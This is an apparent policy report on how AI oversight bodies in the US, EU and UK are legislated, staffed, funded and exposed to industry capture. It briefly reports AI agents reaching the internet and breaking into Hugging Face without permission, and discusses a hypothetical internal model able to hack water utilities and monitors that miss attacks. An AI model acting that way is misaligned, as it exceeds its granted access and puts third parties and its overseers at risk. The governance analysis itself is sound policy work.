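| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
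| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. They would have both an auditor and a verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says the auditor certifies that the company follows its own framework, while the verifier assesses whether following the framework would reduce catastrophic risk enough. If the framework of the company in the water case required hacking tests only before a public release, the auditor would have nothing to object to, but the verifier should find the framework inadequate.

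Under the July bill, a model's catastrophic risk has been reduced enough when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This test is loose because it lets a very useful model carry a lot of risk. It also requires verifiers to weigh benefits like faster software engineering against a small chance of poisoned water, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

If the verifier decided that the water utility model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had much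 less protection in June. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a company could at least challenge another letter like the one in June.

Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the fine for a single violation would exceed the EU's maximum of 3% of revenue after about two months.

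The company's best argument would be that the risk isn't imminent, because only its own engineers use the model and none of them wants to attack a water plant. The secretary could reply that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone wanting them to. The case would be close, and the outcome would depend on how well the company had isolated the model.

The July version has gaps that matter for this kind of model. It counts only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model that reached the same hacking ability with less computation would escape it. The regulator could raise that threshold by rule but, according to the summary, could not lower it. The revenue test would keep a company with billions from investors but no product yet in the lowest tier, without a duty to report risks from internal use, even if it had the most dangerous model in the country. It is also unclear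 how much the regulator could do with the reports, because *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, according to the title of a critique on the forum LessWrong.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A written law would at least tell developers what they have to show and to whom. But as Hashim and colleagues describe the Act, it requires approval only for release, so it would not stop the engineers in the water case.

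Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three, and it fits the water case best. Government evaluators inside the company would test a model against government standards before the company's engineers started using it. Good tests would find the hacking ability three weeks earlier than the company did, and the commerce secretary could then block the model. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the emergency power is meant for serious and immediate dangers, and companies that break the rules would face civil penalties.

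Even testing a model just before internal deployment may come too late for some accidents. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission during training runs, before there was a finished model to deploy. Evaluators who work at the company might notice such accidents during training.

The bills also differ on who should do the testing. The Foundation for American Innovation favours private verifiers because the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity, and because competition should make them better. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that private assessors would have to build their capacity from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent. The small number of companies does favour a government team, because competition works less well when so few customers decide which verifiers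 stay in business. The July FRONTIER Act itself would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers are still independent. But a government team would have to compete with the companies for staff.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the coding model broke into a real water utility, the company would have to pay even though nobody had told the model to do it. This gives the company a reason to isolate the model properly, whether or not an evaluator is watching. That incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, where the damage could exceed the company's worth.

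### Limits on pace

The SAFE AI Act's most unusual provision would let CAISI require developers to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to model development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Under a limit on growth, a company might commit to raising its best model's score on a capability index by no more than 10 points a year. If an internal model in June scored 12 points higher than the best one in January, the company would have to stop, or at least stop using the model to build the next one, until CAISI was satisfied. The water utility test might then not have been a surprise, because the jump in general ability would have triggered a closer look first.

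Choosing an index of progress is difficult because two measures of the same models can differ widely, as Kaplan's figures show, and a company near its limit would prefer whichever measure made its progress look slower. Limits on inputs, such as the number of chips a company uses for research, are easier to check but don't account for progress from better training methods. CAISI could use both kinds of limit and treat a breach of either as a reason to investigate.

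"Meaningful" oversight also needs a definition. If agents propose 10,000 experiments a day and one researcher approves them during an eight-hour shift, each experiment gets less than three seconds of attention, yet the company could truthfully report that a person had approved them all. A useful rule would have to specify which decisions a person must understand before approving, such as changes to the code that trains the next model, and let the agents proceed with the rest.

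Developers are also trying to influence which of these designs becomes law. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Inspectors across borders

National laws can't show the United States and China what each other's developers are doing. Belfield and others have therefore proposed an international inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check that none has gone missing. The agency can't shut down a reactor itself, but its board can report a country that cheats to the UN Security Council.

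The IAEA's record is mixed. Its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme, which led the agency to seek wider access in the 1990s. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and later tested a bomb. An AI agency that checked only declared data centres could likewise miss secret ones, and satellites would help find only the larger sites.

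A more serious problem with the comparison is that the nuclear treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but lets the five recognised nuclear powers choose which sites to open. The United States and China, the countries that most need inspecting for frontier AI, are both among those five, and both can veto Security Council action. An agency built on the nuclear model would therefore find it easiest to inspect the countries with the least frontier AI development.

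It would also struggle with the water utility test. Inspectors could count chips and perhaps confirm that a large training run had happened, but a government would refuse to show a rival the result of an internal hacking test. An AAL-4 audit might one day let a country prove that it was keeping an agreement without revealing such results. Until then, the realistic route is for the developer to tell its own government, which decides whether to warn others.

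Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board might help with those warnings. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired from 2011 to 2018. Through that board, finance ministries, central banks and regulators share information about weaknesses in the financial system and agree on standards. Its decisions aren't binding, and each country applies the standards itself. A technology board that worked the same way couldn't stop the engineers from using their model. But American officials could use it to warn Canadian officials that a model can now break into water utilities, without sharing the model or the method. The warning would be relevant to Canada because its utilities often run the same equipment as American ones.

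## Staff, money and access: what an oversight body needs

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside frontier developers, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before advanced models are released. The office carrying out either law would need money, staff who can test a model and judge the result, a legal right to see models and records, secure computers, and methods that measure the right thing.

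A gap in any one of these can waste the others. If officials have the test records for the internal model that can take over a water utility but don't understand hacking, they may file them without acting on them. Skilled testers with no right of access may never hear of the model. If the testers have access but no computers cleared for secrets, intelligence agencies can't share what they know about attacks on water plants, and the testers may build a practice plant with the wrong weaknesses. Oversight bodies also lack some of the methods they need. OpenAI wants CAISI to track loss of control and how fast AI improves itself, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure either.

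Testers without secure computers can often use the developer's, though the developer may then see what they are looking for. A lack of legal access is harder to work around, because testers have to ask the developer for access and it can refuse.

### The AI Office, CAISI and AISI today

The AI Office has strong powers but few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's safety unit had 36 people on July 28, five days before the powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had earlier said that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

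McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported on July 31 that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Two months later, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, so it isn't clear where the 38 went. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders (2026) in the Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*. AI Founders expects that a team of 36 will mostly follow up complaints.

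Senior hiring has also been slow. The safety unit in the European Commission's AI Office had no head for about a year and a half, until December 2025, and the office still had no lead scientific adviser at that point (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

CAISI is smaller still. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from a think tank allied with President Trump, puts its staff at 20 to 30. It also lists 15 tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISI, from testing Chinese models for bias to helping plan secure data centres. That leaves at most two people per task on average. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

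CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The move would take away at least a tenth of the staff.

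AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. If CAISI's $10 million is an eighth of AISI's budget, AISI gets roughly $80 million a year.

| | AI Office | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, with 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit | 20 to 30 | About 250, including about 90 technical staff (2025) |
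| Money | €46.5 million to start with | $10 million a year | Roughly $80 million a year |
| Access to closed models | Compulsory, under the AI Act | By agreement | By agreement |

Output is harder to compare than staff size. CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments in about two years, or roughly 20 a year. With 25 people, it could have spent an average of at most 1.25 years of staff time on each assessment. The true figure must be well below that, because the same people also write standards and advise other agencies. Under the June executive order, a review can last up to 30 days.

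### What the companies pay

In 2025 the US government capped salaries for nearly all its technical staff at $195,200, and total pay including bonuses at $250,600. The median software engineer in the AI industry earned over $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute, and Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth up to $1.5 billion. Engineers who join the government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The EU's AI Office recently advertised jobs paying between $55,000 and $120,000, although EU staff pay very little tax.

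Pay isn't the only thing that affects hiring. AISI can't match the companies' salaries either, yet it hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It pays more than the civil service usually does, accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and avoided much of the usual bureaucracy. The AI Office may hire only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and takes months to make an offer. Transformer reports that some candidates took other jobs while they waited, and that at least two of the office's staff left for AISI in 2025. Because AISI differs from the AI Office in all these ways, it's unclear how much of its success came from pay.

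### How many supervisors?

Banking gives a rough idea of how many people continuous supervision takes. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank groups, or 120 to 160 people in all. At the same ratio, supervising six frontier developers (the five main American ones and one more) would take 90 to 120 people.

The ratio could be too high, because the biggest banks have far more employees and lines of business than OpenAI or Anthropic. It could also be too low, because bank examiners share the work with other regulators and have had decades to agree on measures of risk. AI supervisors would have to develop many of their measures while using them.

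If each body divided its staff evenly among six developers, CAISI would have about four people per developer, the AI Office's safety unit six or seven, and AISI, with 90 technical staff, 15. Fifteen is the bottom of the Federal Reserve's range, but AISI's staff also do research, so it couldn't put all 90 on supervision. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to see an unreleased model.

CAISI's budget is about $400,000 per employee, including computing. At that rate, 90 to 120 supervisors would cost $36 million to $48 million a year. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody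 could yet say how much CAISI needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. If CAISI received $100 million but the cap remained, it might have money for supervisors it wasn't allowed to hire.

### Secure computers

Testing a model takes much less computing power than training it. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to strain CAISI's budget more than the cost of running models.

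In 2025, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said that, as far as he knew, no one else in the Defense Department had as much computing power on classified networks. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with one terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them. Central Command's 28 chips could hold two copies of such a model, with little memory to spare.

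Suppose testers repeated AISI's hacking test there, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. If each copy of the model processed 1,000 tokens a second, testing one model would take almost six days. That is slow but possible, though two agencies would struggle to test different models in the same week.

The America First Policy Institute wants secure data centres with at least 100,000 H100s, shared among agencies and perhaps ready in 18 months. Testers need only a small fraction of those chips, and a few hundred reserved for them would help more than low-priority access to all 100,000. Providing computers is simpler than arranging access to intelligence, which requires clearances for CAISI's staff and a way for other agencies to pass them secret material. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks these arrangements don't yet exist in usable form, and that setting them up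 may be harder than gathering the intelligence was.

### Thirty releases a year

Suppose developers release 30 models a year that need testing, and each review takes 30 days. These numbers are only illustrative. The average number of reviews under way is the rate of arrival multiplied by the time each one takes:

L = (30 / 365) × 30 ≈ 2.5

If a review occupies eight people, that is 20 people on average, which is all of CAISI on the lower estimate of its size.

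The average understates the workload in busy weeks. If releases came at random and each review started as soon as the model was released, four or more reviews would be under way about a quarter of the time, and five or more about a tenth. Five reviews would need 40 people. Real releases are probably more clustered than this, because developers like to respond to a rival's launch with their own.

If the office has three teams and six models arrive in the same week, the teams finish the first three after about 30 days, then start the other three and finish them after about 60. The outcome for the second group depends on the legal consequence of missing a deadline.

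*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026, would make CAISI tests compulsory but let a developer release its model if the tests missed their deadline. The blueprint doesn't specify the number of days. If the limit were 30 days, the second three models in the example could go on sale before anyone had started testing them.

In its June analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that this rule binds developers least when CAISI is most overloaded. It suggests either funding CAISI to match the workload or replacing automatic release with a limited extension. The blueprint would make testing compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. But an office that can handle an average month may still fall behind in a busy one, and a developer that knew the queue was long could choose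 to submit then.

A short extension is the better default. If CAISI could take 30 more days for models that score above a threshold on a quick first test, it could clear the harmless ones early and reserve its teams for the rest. Developers of the riskiest models would wait longest, which seems right.

Meeting a deadline can also do harm. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data. If the pattern is real, tired reviewers may approve drugs they would otherwise have questioned, and an AI tester with two days left could make the same mistake.

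Helen Toner has proposed testing each developer's best internal model every quarter, which for six developers would add 24 tests a year to the queue. If each test took 30 days, the average number of reviews under way at once would rise from 2.5 to 4.4, not counting updates to models already on sale.

### Charging the developers

Large American banks and nuclear plants already pay for much of their own supervision. If six frontier developers split a $48 million bill equally, each would pay $8 million, or 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The oversight body would also avoid an annual fight in Congress over its funding.

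Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992 under the law that introduced those review deadlines. The agency hired more reviewers, and approval times fell by roughly half over the next decade, which is good evidence that fees can speed up reviews. But the arrangement weakens the agency's independence, because the law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before Congress renews it.

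A worse case is the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator funded by fees from the banks it supervised. One bank, Washington Mutual, paid 12 to 15% of those fees, and banks could switch to another regulator whose rules they preferred. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the regulator two years later. If six AI developers funded an office equally, each would pay about 17%, a larger share than Washington Mutual's. The fee should therefore be a permanent levy that developers can't avoid by choosing a different overseer, and the office's budget shouldn't shrink if one of them goes out of business.

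### Paying more, or borrowing people

Congress could also let an AI office pay above the normal scale. Federal law already allows "critical position pay" for some posts, and the Pentagon can hire a limited number of experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules. The America First Policy Institute would extend the Pentagon's scheme to as many as 20 AI experts at each agency, which would nearly double CAISI's staff. OpenAI suggests copying the hiring powers Congress gave the government's semiconductor programme, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that these speed up hiring without closing the pay gap.

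Higher pay does little by itself to reduce staff's independence, and it gives them less reason to look for their next job at a developer. The risk is that changes that raise pay may also weaken protection against dismissal. The America First Policy Institute counts strong protection of this kind among the things that make agencies slow to hire. But an evaluator who has to tell a minister that a popular model is dangerous needs it, so an office should be able to hire quickly without being able to fire at will.

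Secondment, where someone works for the government for a limited time and then returns to their employer, avoids part of the pay problem. A federal scheme already brings in staff from universities and nonprofits, and the government can share the cost with the home institution. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, recruits groups of 1,000 fellows for one or two years and drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That suggests plenty of technical people would accept government pay for a while, though it doesn't show how many of them could test a frontier model.

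The America First Policy Institute also proposes a reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. Two members working the full 130 days would roughly equal one full-time employee. This is the riskiest arrangement for testing frontier models, because a reservist could examine a rival's unreleased model and return to their own company within months. University researchers would be safer if they don't depend on developers for grants or computing power. Reservists from a developer would have to stay away from their employer's models and those of its competitors, which would leave them little to test because there are so few developers.

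### Contractors

An office can also pay outsiders to do some of the work. In October 2026 the data company Scale, in partnership with CAISI, published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An office of 25 people would struggle to write a good chemistry test alongside its other work. But Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Someone at CAISI should therefore know enough chemistry to check whether DualChem favours Meta's models, though the stake alone doesn't show that it does.

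The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. That is true of much testing, but it overlooks the tests CAISI and AISI run. An evaluator that gets its next contract from the government has less reason to please a developer, unless it also sells to developers. Few firms are qualified to do evaluations, and many of them also sell to developers.

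Contractors can also introduce mistakes. Irregular, which built tests for Anthropic, didn't know that its test machines had internet access, and neither did Anthropic. A government that outsourced its tests would need its own engineers to check for such errors.

The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that private assessors are needed for five or so developers. It accepts that the number of assessments could grow as versions and internal models multiply, and that a mix of government and private assessors would then be reasonable. A mix would also help with uneven workloads, since government staff could handle the usual two or three reviews and accredited contractors could take the less sensitive ones when six models arrive at once.

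### Letting AI read the reports

AI tools could save the most labour. The first stage of Anthropic's large search for incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which software narrowed down to four serious cases. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 85 working years to get through them all, and no office described here could do that by hand.

AI tools also miss things, as some of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. An office that used similar tools would miss the same kinds of things, so its staff should also read a random sample of what the software dismissed.

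Relying on AI tools threatens an oversight body's independence in an unusual way, because the best tools come from the companies it supervises. An office that used Claude to read Anthropic's incident reports would depend on Anthropic to keep the model available and unbiased, and might be sending the company confidential questions. The office could instead run a model with published weights on its own computers, accept somewhat weaker results, and have another developer's model check a sample. This would require secure computers and engineers who could tell when the two models were making the same mistake.

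## How regulated companies can come to steer their overseers

An oversight office can have enough staff, money and access and still end up serving the companies it oversees. Suppose a supervisor learns that a developer's internal model can take over a water utility. She has the power to shut down the model, but gives the company another month because its managers say a shutdown would ruin their quarterly results. Her decision is an example of regulatory capture if it was bad for the public and she made it because of the company's influence.

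The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation themselves and benefit from it, especially when it keeps out competitors. Many people at the time saw regulation as a way to protect the public from badly working markets. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s, when lorries were taking freight from the railways.

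*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture more broadly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The outcome could be a rule that shuts out rivals, but also a weak rule, no rule at all, or a good rule that nobody enforces.

By this definition, ordinary lobbying isn't capture, whether it fails or persuades officials to adopt a good rule. Neither is a terrible decision that officials make without any help from industry. Officials also need technical advice from companies. If a developer tells CAISI that models can cheat on one of its hacking tests, CAISI should fix the test. If the developer says the test is unrealistically hard, that may also be true, but CAISI needs someone who can check.

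The first condition is harder to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Someone who cares most about getting new medicines quickly may approve of a rule that someone worried about catastrophic accidents considers a product of regulatory capture.

### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews, including one with a group, in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which industry can influence policy, asked them to add any that were missing, and asked which mattered most in AI.

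| Mechanism | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling lawmakers that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Academic influence | 10 | Funding laboratories that can't afford enough computing power |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives |
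| Media influence | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money or invitations to speak |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down a body that writes standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |

Most interviewees didn't think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues cite 2023 figures showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, and that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission members held on AI were with industry.

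Interviews are a sensible way to study influence, since much of it happens in private. A former staffer can explain how a company steered a meeting, which no lobbying register would show. But the number of interviews that mention a mechanism doesn't measure how well it works. Agenda-setting came up in almost four times as many interviews as donations, yet one large donation might change more votes than a hundred presentations about China. The sample was also small and not random.

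Above all, interviews can't establish what Congress would have done without the lobbying, which someone would need to know to show that the second condition holds. Their findings also go out of date. In early 2024 nobody was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, and the big AI campaign funds didn't exist yet. Interviewees would probably mention donations more often now.

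### Jobs, money and a shared outlook

In material capture, officials favour a company because they hope to gain something from it, often a job. Former officials are valuable to companies partly because they know whom to contact in government. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

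The prospect of a job in industry can also affect officials while they are still in government. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. An AI evaluator might feel the same temptation more strongly, because a developer can pay several times a government salary and there are only a few developers to work for.

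Officials who spend every day with a company's engineers may come to share the engineers' view of which risks are serious and which delays are unreasonable. This is called cultural capture, and it can happen without anyone gaining from it. One interviewee said that politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

The case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how a regulator can start to weigh costs as a company does. In autumn 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the plant shut down by the end of the year so it could be inspected for cracks. The owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in spring, and the commission agreed to mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission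 had agreed to wait largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. There was no accident, but the case nearly meets both conditions.

Discretion makes this kind of failure hard to notice. When a supervisor can decide how long a company gets to fix its security, outsiders can't easily tell sensible patience from favouritism, and much of the evidence is confidential. By contrast, if the law gives a company 15 days to report an incident, anyone who knows the dates can see whether the agency excused a late report.

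Dependence on a company's data adds to the problem. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. A supervisor who receives only the developer's summary of a million transcripts is in much the same position, and can reach the conclusion the developer wanted even if she is honest.

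### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have independent evaluators check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

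Even then, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, Hashim writes, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so only Congress could strengthen those rules. Some parts of the draft, including those on company security and the risks of automating AI research, were better than the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

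*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of a power as large as halting a model. Anthropic, he said, would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators. On December 7 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

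Anthropic has good reason to worry about abuse after the Commerce Department's letter in June. But the FRONTIER Act already offered a better solution in its emergency orders, which a company can quickly challenge afterwards. Mowshowitz also wants the model taken down before any dispute begins, because some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

The draft doesn't count as capture, because Congress hasn't passed it. If it had become law unchanged, it would probably have met both conditions, since it would have replaced state rules with a federal system that officials couldn't tighten as models improved. Legislators have since moved the other way. The October version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden much the same state laws, but the November revision leaves stronger ones in place.

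### Auditors and credit ratings

The companies in the White House accord will choose and pay their own auditors, so Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis applies to them too.

A bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a bond needed a rating to sell it. The bank could sound out several agencies and hire the one that seemed most generous. The same few banks kept returning with new bonds, so a strict agency risked losing a lot of business. Because ratings involved judgement, it was hard to prove that an agency had been too generous. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also misjudged house prices, so the way banks paid them explains only part of the failure. But investors and regulators relied on those ratings,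 and this case meets both conditions much better than anything in AI so far.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects the same kind of competition under Anthropic's draft. He argues that if evaluators need no licence, they will compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The draft forbids fees that depend on the result, but the developer still decides whether to hire the auditor again. An auditor that earns $3 million a year from one developer would get this year's fee whatever it found, but it could lose next year's. There are only about five large developers, so few auditors could easily afford to lose one as a client.

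An audit under the accord has no legal effect, so a company gains less from a lenient audit than a bank gained from a good rating. This would change if a law accepted the audit as proof of safety. Some evaluators, such as METR at Anthropic, have more independence than others. It is too early to judge the results, because the December 31 deadline for hiring the auditors hasn't passed. The accord is itself a policy that could have been captured, but showing this would require evidence that the companies had talked the government out of something stronger.

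### Campaign money on both sides

Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited money on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them opposed each other over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million across 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave at least $25 million. The nonprofit behind the opposing Public First network said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). By December 1 the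 network's Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million and its Republican arm $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

Anthropic gave that nonprofit at least $20 million on the condition that it didn't use the money to influence federal elections. The gift could still help fund campaigns, because paying for a group's other work can free up other donors' money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Both networks include nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, so nobody outside them knows exactly how much came from AI companies and their staff.

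The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost the competitive general-election race on which it had spent the most, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

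That may understate what the donors gained. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency industry doing the same to reward loyal politicians and inflate its win rate. A candidate who was going to win anyway will be in Congress when a committee votes on an AI bill, and may remember who helped. The $8.1 million spent against Bores may also have led other members to avoid the subject.

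None of this yet amounts to capture. The two networks wanted different policies, and Congress has given neither what it asked for. Inaction doesn't especially suit Leading the Future, because it leaves the state laws in force. Better evidence of capture would be a legislator who, for no other obvious reason, dropped support for a safety bill soon after one of the networks spent money in the district, though it would take more than one such legislator to change a law.

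### Would large developers welcome heavy rules?

Critics of AI regulation often make Stigler's original argument, that big companies want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Wei and colleagues suspect that some companies have self-interested reasons for accusing others of regulatory capture, and give Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Its founders have since become the largest donors to the campaign against stricter rules, though they could still be right about their competitors.

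Regulation can plausibly favor large companies, because the same compliance cost takes a smaller share of their revenue. A rule that costs $8 million a year to follow takes 0.04% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 16% at one with $50 million. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little extra while its competitors have to catch up.

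But only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said that developers hadn't yet made a commercial success of their products and so had little to protect, which is much less true now. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The 2026 evidence mostly suggests that companies are seeking weaker rules. Anthropic's draft would have made it harder to block a dangerous model, and Brockman gave money to a network that opposes stricter state laws. The state laws also don't seem designed to protect large developers, since they put their heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue. Licensing would be more suspicious if it had no exemption for small companies, or if it banned publishing a model's weights without good evidence of danger,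 because the companies that sell access to closed models would gain the most.

Accusations of regulatory capture can themselves lead to deregulation. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where claims that regulators had been captured helped to justify deregulating the ride-hailing business. An AI company could use the same argument to remove a rule that works.

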